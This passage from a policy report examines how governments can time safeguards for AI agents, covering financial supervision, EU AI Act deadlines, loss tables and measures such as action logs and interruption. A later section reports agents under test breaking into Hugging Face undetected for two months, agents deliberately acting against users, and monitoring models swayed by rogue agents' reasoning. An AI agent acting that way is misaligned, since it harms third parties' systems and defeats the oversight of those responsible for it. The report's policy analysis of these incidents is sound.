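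The survey also found that the ten largest users among the respondents accounted for 62% of the high-materiality systems reported, meaning those that matter most to the firm. A supervisor should visit those ten firms first, since that would cover most of these systems.

Firms' controls are weaker than their caution about autonomy suggests. Suppliers provide 53% of the high-materiality systems, and only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a cloud provider. According to a Financial Times report relayed in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 24% of firms understand their third-party systems in depth and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's assurances. A bank that forbids its AI agents to trade may therefore still know little about the model behind its fraud checks.

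The firms' record on governance is mixed too. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA thinks many firms under-invest in governance. One firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment, while others added governance only afterwards.

### What financial regulators can see

Most financial regulators collect little data on AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities between October 2025 and January 2026, and about 120 of them answered the questions on data.

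| What the authority collects data on | Collects now | Plans to within two years | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far firms have adopted AI | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| Discrimination or systemic bias | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| Market movements that AI systems cause together | 5% | 37% | 57% |

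If every authority carried out its plans, 58% would be measuring adoption by about the start of 2028. The bottom row is more worrying, because only a regulator can easily see what many firms' systems do at the same moment. The article in 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs drifted into manipulating prices by responding to one another, without communicating. In a case like that, each firm's own records might look normal.

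Participation in the Cambridge survey was voluntary, and authorities interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. The true share of authorities that collect data may therefore be below 24%.

British authorities know more than most about how financial firms use AI. Besides the survey, the FCA runs an AI Lab where firms try out products, including payments made by agents, and it has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant AI failures and near-misses. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, wrote that its Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. Few firms yet let agents act in these areas, so the authorities are studying this use before it becomes common.

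The Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach, which Breeden rejected. The committee had a stronger case about suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party, which lets regulators oversee its services to financial firms, but it had designated none by April 2026. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complaining that these powers were "sitting unused". A minister told the committee that the first decisions should come during 2026. The delay matters because three companies account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in the Bank's survey.

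Customers' own use of chatbots is another blind spot. According to The Paypers, 80% of inexperienced investors under about 40 have used AI for help with their investments, but only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they act on its advice. Tools that give general information currently fall outside financial regulation, and the FCA's chief executive told Parliament in October that this may eventually have to change.

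### The UK trial that tracked payment tools

The Bank's survey runs every two years, which is slow for tracking agents. To get earlier evidence, the Bank worked with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, on a trial that monitored published agent tools. Staff from both organisations adapted the collection of public tools that Stein assembled at the institute so that officials could anticipate new kinds of deployment.

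The monitor picks out the servers with tools that can make payments. A language model then sorts them by how much autonomy they allow, and the monitor tracks their number and downloads each month. The number of payment servers rose more than thirtyfold between January 2025 and February 2026, a period entirely between the 2024 and 2026 editions of the Bank's survey.

The authorities also learned from the tools what to ask about. Stein found a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrencies, where regulators have less oversight and a mistaken payment is harder to reverse. A supervisor who knows this can interview the companies that publish these tools or ask them for usage data, instead of sending a general questionnaire to every bank.

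A published tool is weak evidence that agents are making payments, because outsiders can't see whether an agent has moved money with it. The sorting by autonomy is also approximate. People checking a sample agreed with the model 83% of the time, but a chance-corrected measure of agreement was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Stein therefore proposes measuring the payments themselves, including what share agents make, whether those payments cluster in one market or at one time of day, whether they move together, and whether they strain the payment system. Only the authorities and the payment companies could collect such data. The trial shows that a regulator can spot a new kind of agent action early and cheaply, but there is no public evidence yet that it changed a supervisory decision.

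### What companies report about their own controls

Outside finance, planners often have to rely on surveys in which managers rate their own organisations. The most quoted figures of 2026 come from two surveys by the consulting firm Deloitte.

| Figure | What it counts | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Leaders who call their business processes "highly prepared" for agents | 501 US leaders at organisations at least piloting agents, April–June 2026 |
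| 26% | Leaders who call their risk, security and governance prepared for agents | The same 501 |
| 21% | Companies that report a mature model for governing autonomous agents | 3,235 leaders in 24 countries, August–September 2025 |

The 26% figure for governance, from a News Anyway article, probably leaves out the best-prepared companies. Deloitte's own press release gives 39% for leaders who are "prepared" or "highly prepared" on risk, security and governance. The release also gives 21% for business processes, which is the sum of the 16% who chose "prepared" and the 5% who chose "highly prepared". The 39% is probably a similar sum, of 26% who chose "prepared" and about 13% who chose "highly prepared", so 26% understates the share of companies that are ready by a third.

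The 5% is a poor measure of safety because Deloitte asked about processes to learn whether companies could rebuild their work around agents. Most of the leaders it interviewed were adding agents to existing processes, which Deloitte calls "layering". A hospital that adds a booking agent but still has a nurse confirm bookings would look unprepared by this standard, though a regulator might prefer that to a redesigned process.

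Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), the source of the 21% figure for companies with mature governance of agents, argues that agents are spreading faster than the safeguards around them. At the time of the survey, 23% of companies used agents at least moderately, so moderate use was about as common as mature governance, though not necessarily in the same companies. The gap is in the forecast, because 74% expected at least moderate use within two years. If the share with mature governance stayed at 21%, more than two-thirds of those companies would lack it. The report does not define "mature", so two companies with identical controls could answer differently.

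Deloitte sells advice on preparing for agents, including through a practice with Google Cloud that News Anyway mentions, and low readiness scores help to sell that advice. But the respondents run their companies' agent projects, and few managers like to rate their own work poorly. These biases push the scores in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. A regulator can get better evidence by choosing one live agent and asking for the log of its last twenty actions, the name of the person who can stop it, and the date someone last stopped it.

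### Health care

Allen reports that AI use in health care and social assistance lags behind that in finance and professional services, in both the Census Bureau's survey and the population survey. Part of the difference comes from how statisticians classify companies. Drug makers count as manufacturers and life-science research firms as professional services, so the sector's rate mainly reflects AI use by hospitals, clinics and care providers.

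In health care, expected use differs between clinical and office work, because diagnostic tools spend years on approval and integration, while an agent that handles appointments needs no clinical trial. One health-care organisation that Deloitte interviewed is preparing to use agents to help patients who ask for an urgent appointment and want to know what they will pay. One agent would find nearby clinics, another would look up the patient's insurance terms, and a third would combine the answers. None of them makes a diagnosis, but a wrong answer could delay urgent treatment, so counting only diagnostic tools would understate the share of high-stakes uses.

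Published tools show little clinical autonomy so far. Stein found some tools for managing medication, but most tools for high-stakes occupations handle the less risky parts of the job. Hospitals' private systems may have more autonomy.

Interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found near-total human oversight of supposedly autonomous systems in American health care, so controls there are strong in one respect. Controls also reduce use, so low use can be a sign that the rules are working. The research firm Forrester, quoted in ITPro's *Most enterprises are still unprepared to operationalize it*, says that companies must log every autonomous action and be able to defend it to an auditor, and that the cost of doing so is now too high. ITPro names finance and health care as the sectors most affected.

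The regulator sees less. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, which shows what hospitals may buy but not which hospitals use a device, or how. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software for administrative support from the legal definition of a medical device, so a pure booking or billing agent would not appear on the list. If a hospital stopped requiring a nurse to confirm each booking, the agency would have no routine way of finding out.

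### Public administration

The Census Bureau's business survey leaves out public administration, so a planner has to ask public-sector staff directly or start with data on part of the sector. The Cambridge survey provides such data because it includes financial authorities, which are public bodies. Of these authorities, 20% had moved beyond pilots to what the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calls advanced adoption, half the rate among financial firms, and 48% were still exploring AI or barely using it. Advanced adoption was 10% among authorities in poorer countries and 33% among those in richer ones. Central banks tend to be better funded than the average ministry, so local offices are probably further behind.

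Of the authorities that answered, 78% expected AI to be significant or transformative for their objectives by 2030. When asked what held back their own use of AI, 48% named a lack of AI training, 47% a lack of talent, 46% the quality or availability of data, and 45% technology and infrastructure.

A large share of public-sector tasks are high-stakes because people cannot go elsewhere. A customer whose bank refuses a loan can try another bank, but someone whose benefit claim fails can appeal to only one office. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* reports that some public bodies use agents to cover staff shortages. That is a reasonable motive, but an office that lacks staff to process claims probably also lacks staff to check the agent's decisions.

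In this sector, the body that oversees AI is often also the one using it. The FCA is building AI tools to help supervise 60,000 firms that will come under its money-laundering remit in 2028, and an agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report market transactions. If the agent overlooked one kind of misconduct, its reports would not show the omission. To look for such omissions, an outside auditor could have people re-examine a random sample of the firms the agent had cleared.

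Such an audit usually starts with a list of systems. A 2022 law requires American federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and to publish them where practicable. An auditor can learn from an inventory that a benefits agency uses an agent, but would still need to find out whether the agent recommends decisions or makes them.

### How a sector with less use can have the larger gap

A sector's governance gap is the amount of high-stakes use without working controls. It depends on the product of the answers to questions 1, 3 and 4, so a high rate of use matters less than planners often assume. The following example uses invented numbers for two sectors with 1,000 organisations each.

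| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that use agents | 800 | 200 |
| Of these, organisations with a high-stakes use | 80 (10%) | 100 (50%) |
| Of these, organisations without working controls | 8 (10%) | 60 (60%) |

Sector B has a quarter of Sector A's use but seven and a half times its gap, so a ministry that ranked sectors by adoption would send its inspectors to A, where the gap is smaller. If use in B doubled and nothing else changed, B's gap would grow to 120 organisations.

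The result depends heavily on the controls, which are the hardest part to measure. If only 10% of B's high-stakes users lacked working controls, as in A, B's gap would be 10 organisations, almost the same as A's. Health care today may be close to this version of B, with modest use, serious tasks and a person checking nearly everything. If hospitals stopped checking, the gap could rise from 10 to 60 with no increase in adoption, so adoption surveys would not show the change.

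Finance, like sector A, uses AI heavily and is reluctant to let agents make high-stakes decisions. The answers about suppliers suggest that more than 10% of its important systems lack adequate controls, but British supervisors know which firms to visit. Public administration is a concern even though its use is probably still low, because its stakes are high, its staff are short of training, and often no outside body oversees it. If a government can closely examine only one sector this year, its own offices are a good choice, because it can order them to answer.

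### Small firms

Small firms are found across sectors, and the five questions have different answers for them. American firms with fewer than 50 staff are a little more than half as likely to use AI as those with 250 or more. The gap is narrower for generative AI. Allen notes that in the Atlanta survey of executives, the use of language models was similar in every size class except the largest.

Money is not much of a barrier to adoption. In the Cambridge survey, 53% of financial firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, yet reported mature use of generative AI and agents. Small firms can also acquire agents without choosing to, when a supplier adds them to software the firms already have.

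Small firms mostly use agents for low-stakes tasks. For example, a florist's agent that orders too many tulips harms only the florist. Payroll and tax are exceptions. Few small firms have anyone to test the software, so the owner who switches on an agent is usually the only person who could check it.

About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, and no regulator can visit them all, but they buy their software from far fewer suppliers. Suppose 50,000 small firms use the same bookkeeping program, and its supplier adds an agent that files each firm's tax return. If the agent gets 1% of the returns wrong, the tax office receives 500 faulty returns, many with the same mistake. If each return recorded which program had filed it, the tax office could notice the pattern before any of the owners did.

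## Comparing the forecast with the time rules take

A rule can take effect years after officials start drafting it, so planners should use the forecast for the date it takes effect. About 25% of American firms use AI now. If a legislature began a law in January 2027 and took 40 months, as the EU did with its AI Act, the law would take effect in May 2030. Under the two fitted adoption curves, 44% of firms would be using AI by then if half of all firms eventually adopt it, and 58% if all of them do.

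Suppose a state has 100,000 firms and one inspector can cover 500 of those that use AI. The state would need 50 inspectors at today's rate of AI use, but 88 to 116 when the law took effect. Guidance that took one year would reach firms when about a third of them used AI, and the two curves differ by only 2 points then. They differ by 14 points when the law would take effect, so a longer lead time makes the forecast less certain as well as higher. If the law slipped by another year, forecast use would rise by about 2 more points on the lower curve and about 10 on the higher one.

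The share of firms using AI is the right number only for a rule that covers all of those firms. A law about agents that act without approval would cover fewer.

### Forty months of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost halfway through that period. The Act sorts AI systems by their intended use, which suits a program that scores loan applications, but a model like the one behind ChatGPT has no single use. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to reach their tools, came out three months after the Act entered into force.

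Most duties did not take effect in August 2024, because the EU phased them in over several years. The table gives the dates as amended in 2026.

| Duty | Applies from | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | 46 |
| Rules for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for older models) | 52 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and marking generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking by older systems) | 64 |
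| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 | Added in 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026 | 80 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028, moved from 2 August 2027 | 88 |

The 40 months therefore understate the time rules take. A law that began in January 2027 and followed the Act's full timetable would apply its first high-risk rules in September 2033, well beyond the period for which the adoption curves are useful.

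### How the high-risk dates moved

The high-risk rules are the Act's most demanding requirements for AI systems, covering risk management, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The Commission proposed postponing them on 19 November 2025, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, six days before the rules were originally due to apply. For eight months, companies had to prepare for a deadline that might be postponed.

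The regulation gives two reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. According to the regulation, applying the rules on time would have raised costs without a matching benefit. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, insisted that the Commission was not backing down.

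*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and a later date leaves them in place. The opposite objection is that AI use keeps spreading while the rules are delayed. If European firms adopted AI at the pace of the American curves, their adoption rate would rise by about 10 points between the old date and the new one.

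An exemption for older systems strengthens that objection. If a supplier has lawfully sold one copy of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore reach new employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk rules. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. A benefits office could therefore use a non-compliant system for more than two and a half years after the rules start to apply elsewhere.

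The delay is defensible if the standards arrive in time, because without it companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. But the new deadlines are unconditional, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again. The Commission's guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale is not due until 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

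The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension. That is sound advice for a company, which risks a fine if it counts on an extension that never comes. A government forecasting the Act's effects should still allow for another delay, since the first deadline moved and official guidance has also been late. The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026, and the Commission released only a draft, on 19 May (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

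### How far the Act covers agents

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* argues that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them, but calls its thinking preliminary. An agent that talks to people must already disclose that it is an AI, and the bans apply to agents as to any other system. The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" once, under "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess products.

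Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that orders office supplies is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if an employer uses it to rank job applicants. Under the amended Act, an employer who changes the agent's intended purpose in this way takes on the legal duties of its provider. The original supplier must then help with documents and testing, unless it had clearly ruled out adapting the agent for high-risk uses.

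The Commission's draft guidelines would mostly prevent suppliers from avoiding the rules by describing an agent as a general assistant. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft extends the high-risk category to linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines could still change before the Commission adopts them.

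Complying with the EU AI Act is harder than working out whether it applies. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but an agent that allocates scarce housing must balance speed, need and fraud prevention, and often no single answer is correct. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, also question the required "stop button", because stopping an agent does not reverse a payment it has made. They want the technical standards to address these problems, and in May they expected those standards in late 2026.

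*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. That would rule out some products from December 2027, unless their suppliers sell them earlier and benefit from the exemption. The same drift could end the exemption if regulators decide that it amounts to a significant change in design. Until regulators settle this, suppliers cannot tell which rules apply to them.

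The Commission proposed a law aimed directly at agents, the Digital Fairness Act, only on 11 November 2026 (William Fry, *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents*, 2026). Consumers would choose whether a shopping agent must ask them before every contract, only some, or none. If the agent's provider received a payment for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose the payment and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen.

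The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force. That would be in March 2031 if negotiations took 40 months, or in July 2028 if they took eight, as they did for the 2026 amendments, though a new law is unlikely to pass so quickly. Developers have been publishing payment tools for agents so quickly that consumer agents could be common long before the law applies, although existing consumer law still covers what they buy.

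### Lead times by type of measure

Governments can also use instruments that take more or less time than a new law. The next table applies recent lead times to measures begun in January 2027 and shows the values of the adoption curves at the resulting dates. The European lead times and American adoption rates are only illustrative, and a planner should replace both with local figures.

| Measure | Basis for the estimate | Lead time | Takes effect | US firms using AI then |
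|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing powers | First US demands for documents from AI companies | About 3 months | April 2027 | 27–28% |
| Purchasing terms | Assumed | 3 months for new contracts | April 2027 | Covers only government suppliers |
| Short amendment to a law | EU's 2026 amendments | 8 months | September 2027 | 30–31% |
| Guidance | Assumed | 12 months | January 2028 | 32–34% |
| Secondary rules | EU deadline, plus time for objections | 15–18 months | April–July 2028 | 34–39% |
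| Technical standards | EU high-risk standards | At least 28 months | May 2029 | 40–48% |
| New law | AI Act, to entry into force | 40 months | May 2030 | 44–58% |

The figures leave out some of the work, such as the months officials spend drafting before they publish a proposal. Guidance can also take much longer than a year. The EU published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems 21 months after the Act entered into force. Codes of practice can be quicker. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* dates the first draft of the code on marking AI-generated content to 17 December 2025, less than eight months before the marking duty applied.

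Secondary rules are detailed rules that an executive makes under powers in an existing law. The 2026 amendments gave the Commission about a year to decide where the AI Act overlaps with other product laws and which duties it can therefore limit. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The objection period applies even when a measure of this kind is urgent.

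A government can change its purchasing terms quickly, but the new terms take effect only as existing contracts end. If a ministry's software contracts last four years and end at an even rate, and it starts requiring logs of agents' actions in its standard contract at the start of 2027, the requirement will bind about a quarter of its suppliers by the start of 2028, half by 2029 and all of them by 2031. Binding them sooner would mean paying to reopen existing contracts.

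Using existing powers is usually the fastest option. In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency had opened its investigation only that summer. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC didn't need a new AI law because it can already sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices.

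Regulators can start an inquiry quickly and still take a long time to finish it. In September 2025 the FTC ordered several companies to provide information for a study of chatbots, but the agency's reports on such studies can take years, according to Claims Journal (2025). When it issued the orders, the FTC had already been investigating ChatGPT for about two years. Consumer protection law also limits what the FTC can do. The agency can punish a company for misleading customers about an agent's safety, but this power is a poor substitute for a rule that sets safety requirements before release.

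A law that takes years to write can let a regulator act quickly once its powers take effect. Lawmakers spent years writing the EU AI Act, which gave the Commission's AI Office enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information less than four weeks later, on 29 August, including requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

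*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. It also describes an open letter from three civil society groups urging the EU to be ready to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The letter adds that the EU needs staff who can verify what companies report about themselves, which takes longer to arrange than sending a questionnaire.

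### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, firms and households have built it into their routines, and changing it has become expensive and slow. Better evidence does not entirely remove the dilemma, because an established technology is still hard to change.

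The AI Act ran into both difficulties. Lawmakers chose the high-risk uses in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent came after such apps had spread, but it applied less than five months after it was signed. Banning a harmful app is much easier than replacing a credit-scoring system on which a bank has built its lending, so acting late is a bigger problem in some cases than in others.

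Forecasts can ease the dilemma by giving planners some information before a technology is widespread. Tool monitoring, pilots and firms' plans already show roughly where agents will be used, though not what harm they will do there. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct if they prove wrong. Lawmakers can also prepare a rule early and set the measured threshold at which it takes effect.

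### When the state sets the date

In August 2025 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, announced its AI Plus plan, which aims for more than 70% use of new AI devices, agents and other applications by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Regulators can count back from these dates to find when they have to start work on each rule. The targets can also affect adoption, because officials and state-owned firms have reasons to meet them.

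The 70% figure is a target rather than a forecast, and it is hard to score because it could refer to people, firms or devices. A phone with a built-in chatbot might count even if its owner never opens the chatbot. One indicator of progress is the share of working-age people using Chinese AI apps, which was about 41% to 51% in May 2026. That share would have to rise by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a month to reach 70% by the end of 2027. AI use in South Korea rose by about 1.2 points a month in the year to mid-2026, so the target is plausible if it refers to people using chatbots. The app figures are not evidence that agents will reach 70% of firms.

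China can also write some rules quickly. Its internet regulator published draft rules for public generative AI services in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. At that speed, rules for agents begun in January 2027 could take effect in May, before the target date. Companies would have much less time to point out mistakes in the draft than they had with the AI Act.

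## Choosing safeguards when the timing is uncertain

A planner who knows how long each measure takes still has to choose one without knowing which forecast is right. One way is to estimate each option's loss if agent use grew slowly, at a medium pace or fast, and weight each loss by the chance of that path. The losses in the table are invented and combine the harm agents do with the burden rules put on firms, in units of €100 million.

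| Option | Slow path (30%) | Medium path (50%) | Fast path (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule now | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 12 | 4.4 |
| Prepare now, act on a trigger | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.3 |

To prepare, a government drafts the rule, trains inspectors and starts measuring agent use. The rule takes effect only when a measured value reaches the trigger, a level fixed in advance.

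Making a rule now does worst on the slow path, where firms pay to comply with a rule for agents that hardly anyone uses. Waiting has no loss on the slow path, but on the fast path agents spread for years before a law covers them. Preparing has a loss of 1 on the slow path, because the drafts and inspectors turn out not to be needed, and a loss of 5 on the fast path, because even a prepared rule arrives a little late.

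The expected loss of ruling now is 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.8. The same calculation gives 4.4 for waiting and 2.3 for preparing, so preparing is the best choice on these numbers.

### When preparing stops being the best choice

Preparing has a lower expected loss than ruling now by only half a unit, and only if the government notices the fast path in time. If it notices late, agents will have spread before the rule applies, and the loss on the fast path might rise from 5 to 9. The expected loss from preparing would then be 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.1, and ruling now would be better. The two options are equal when the expected loss on the fast path is 7.5. With these losses, preparing is better as long as the chance of detecting the fast path late is below 62.5%, since 5 + 0.625 × 4 = 7.5.

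The probabilities are also guesses. If the fast path becomes more likely and the other two keep their ratio of three to five, preparing remains the best option until the probability of the fast path reaches 36%. If the fast path is ruled out, waiting beats preparing only when the slow path is more than two-thirds likely. If the fast path has a 5% chance, the slow path must be more than three-quarters likely.

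A planner who distrusts all three probabilities can compare regrets instead. The regret of an option is its extra loss compared with the best option for the path that occurs. On the fast path, ruling now is best with a loss of 3, so preparing has a regret of 2 and waiting a regret of 9. The largest regret on any path is 2 for preparing, 4 for ruling now and 9 for waiting, so preparing is again the best choice. If detection is late, the largest regret for preparing rises to 6, and ruling now becomes the best choice. A government that cares only about its worst loss would rule now in either case, because that loss is 4 for ruling now and at least 5 for preparing.

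No ministry will know the exact losses for its own table, but it can still check which entries would have to change to reverse the choice. Here, the entries to debate are the fast-path loss when detection is late and the loss from an early rule that proves unnecessary.

### A breach before wide adoption

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months before anyone realised. Adoption surveys would not have counted these agents because OpenAI was running them in its own tests, so a trigger based on the share of firms using agents would not have activated.

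Other companies have had smaller incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's May report on agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Neither count shows how common such incidents are, because neither is compared with the total amount of work agents did.

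The breach is a reason to revise the loss table. The loss from waiting is probably above 0 on the slow path, since agents inside a few companies can do harm even while most firms use none. Late detection also looks more likely. OpenAI had direct access to its own agents and took two months to notice, and a regulator that relies on an annual survey would be slower.

### Singapore's framework for agents

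Some safeguards are worth having whichever path deployment takes, and Singapore has published the fullest official guide to them. Its digital development ministry (MDDI) announced the guide in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote it, took comments from more than 60 companies, and published version 1.5 four months later as *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA asks organisations to limit what an agent can do before they deploy it, make named people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do and what they are responsible for.

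IMDA treats an agent's autonomy separately from its action-space, meaning the systems it can reach and what it can change there. A shop can narrow its refund agent's action-space by allowing refunds only to the original card and only up to $50, or it can reduce the agent's autonomy by having a person approve each refund. A clear advantage of narrowing the action-space is that the limits apply even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

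Version 1.5 also compares limits built into the software with limits written into the agent's instructions. If the payment system rejects any refund above $50, the agent can't pay more. If the shop only tells the agent not to refund more than $50, the agent may misread the instruction, or a customer may persuade it to make an exception.

The framework is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework's case studies come from companies that chose to take part, so they show that the advice is workable for firms that want to follow it but give little evidence about other firms.

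### Six measures for every path

A government can start the following measures without settling on a forecast. The times given in weeks are assumptions. The time for outside assessors is based on what Anthropic and OpenAI did in late 2026, and the other times use the lead times for rules and contracts worked out earlier.

| Measure | Who has to build it | Time to first use |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A regulator provides the form and the staff; developers and organisations that run agents report | 3 months under existing powers, 8 with a short amendment to a law |
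| Logs of agent actions | Suppliers add the logging; organisations that run agents keep the logs | 3 months for new public contracts |
| Agent identity | Each organisation issues identities in its own systems; standards bodies agree on a shared format | Weeks in one organisation, at least 28 months for a shared standard |
| Means to interrupt | Suppliers build the control; organisations name the people who can use it | Weeks |
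| Clear liability | Buyers and suppliers write contract terms; legislators settle the rest | 3 months for new contracts, 40 for a new law |
| Outside assessors | AI companies open their systems; independent bodies supply the staff | 1 to 3 months by voluntary agreement |

A regulator would learn from incident reports about harm that adoption surveys miss. In the United States companies still report such incidents voluntarily, and Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress who supports two bills on oversight of advanced AI, told The Indian Express that reporting should be mandatory. If companies had to report every wrong refund, the regulator would receive too many reports to handle, but a rule limited to proven harm would leave out an agent that escaped its test environment and then did nothing. Requiring reports of serious harm and of any case in which an agent got round a limit on its actions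 would avoid both problems.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst incidents. They would establish which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived anyone and whether its training could explain its behavior. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a good argument for letting a regulator set the scope. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI limited them to the week of the attack on Hugging Face and let them into its offices for only a few days. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months, but in less depth.

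Logs record which tools an agent used, what it changed and who approved it. Suppose the hospital's referral tool books an urgent patient for an appointment nine weeks away. With a log, the hospital can check whether the tool misread a poorly scanned letter or gave a legible one the wrong priority, then look for other patients affected by the same error. The organisation that runs the agent has to keep this record, because the model's developer may see only fragments of the agent's activity, as Anthropic does with its customers' agents.

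Someone also has to read the logs, and a busy agent can produce more than people can read. AI can help, but investigators of the Hugging Face breach found that the models they used for analysis were often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the analysis "very credulous". It is therefore safer to log an agent's actions separately from its explanations and have people read a sample of the actions.

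### Identity, interruption and liability

An agent often works through its owner's account, and the bank then can't tell whether the owner or the agent made a payment. Agent identity gives each agent its own credentials. Under Singapore's guidance, as quoted in Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*, organisations should check whether a supplier offers a separate identity for each agent, keys that open only the systems it needs, and detailed logs. If the supplier doesn't, they should consider another one or give the agent less to do. A florist whose bookkeeping agent has its own identity can cap the agent's payments at $200 and cancel its access without being locked out of the bank.

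Cancelling an agent's access is the most dependable way to interrupt it, because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop. But it doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. If a shop's faulty agent sends 60 refunds of $40 an hour and staff notice after three hours, the shop has paid out $7,200. If the shop holds each refund for four hours, staff can cancel all of them, though customers wait a little longer for their money.

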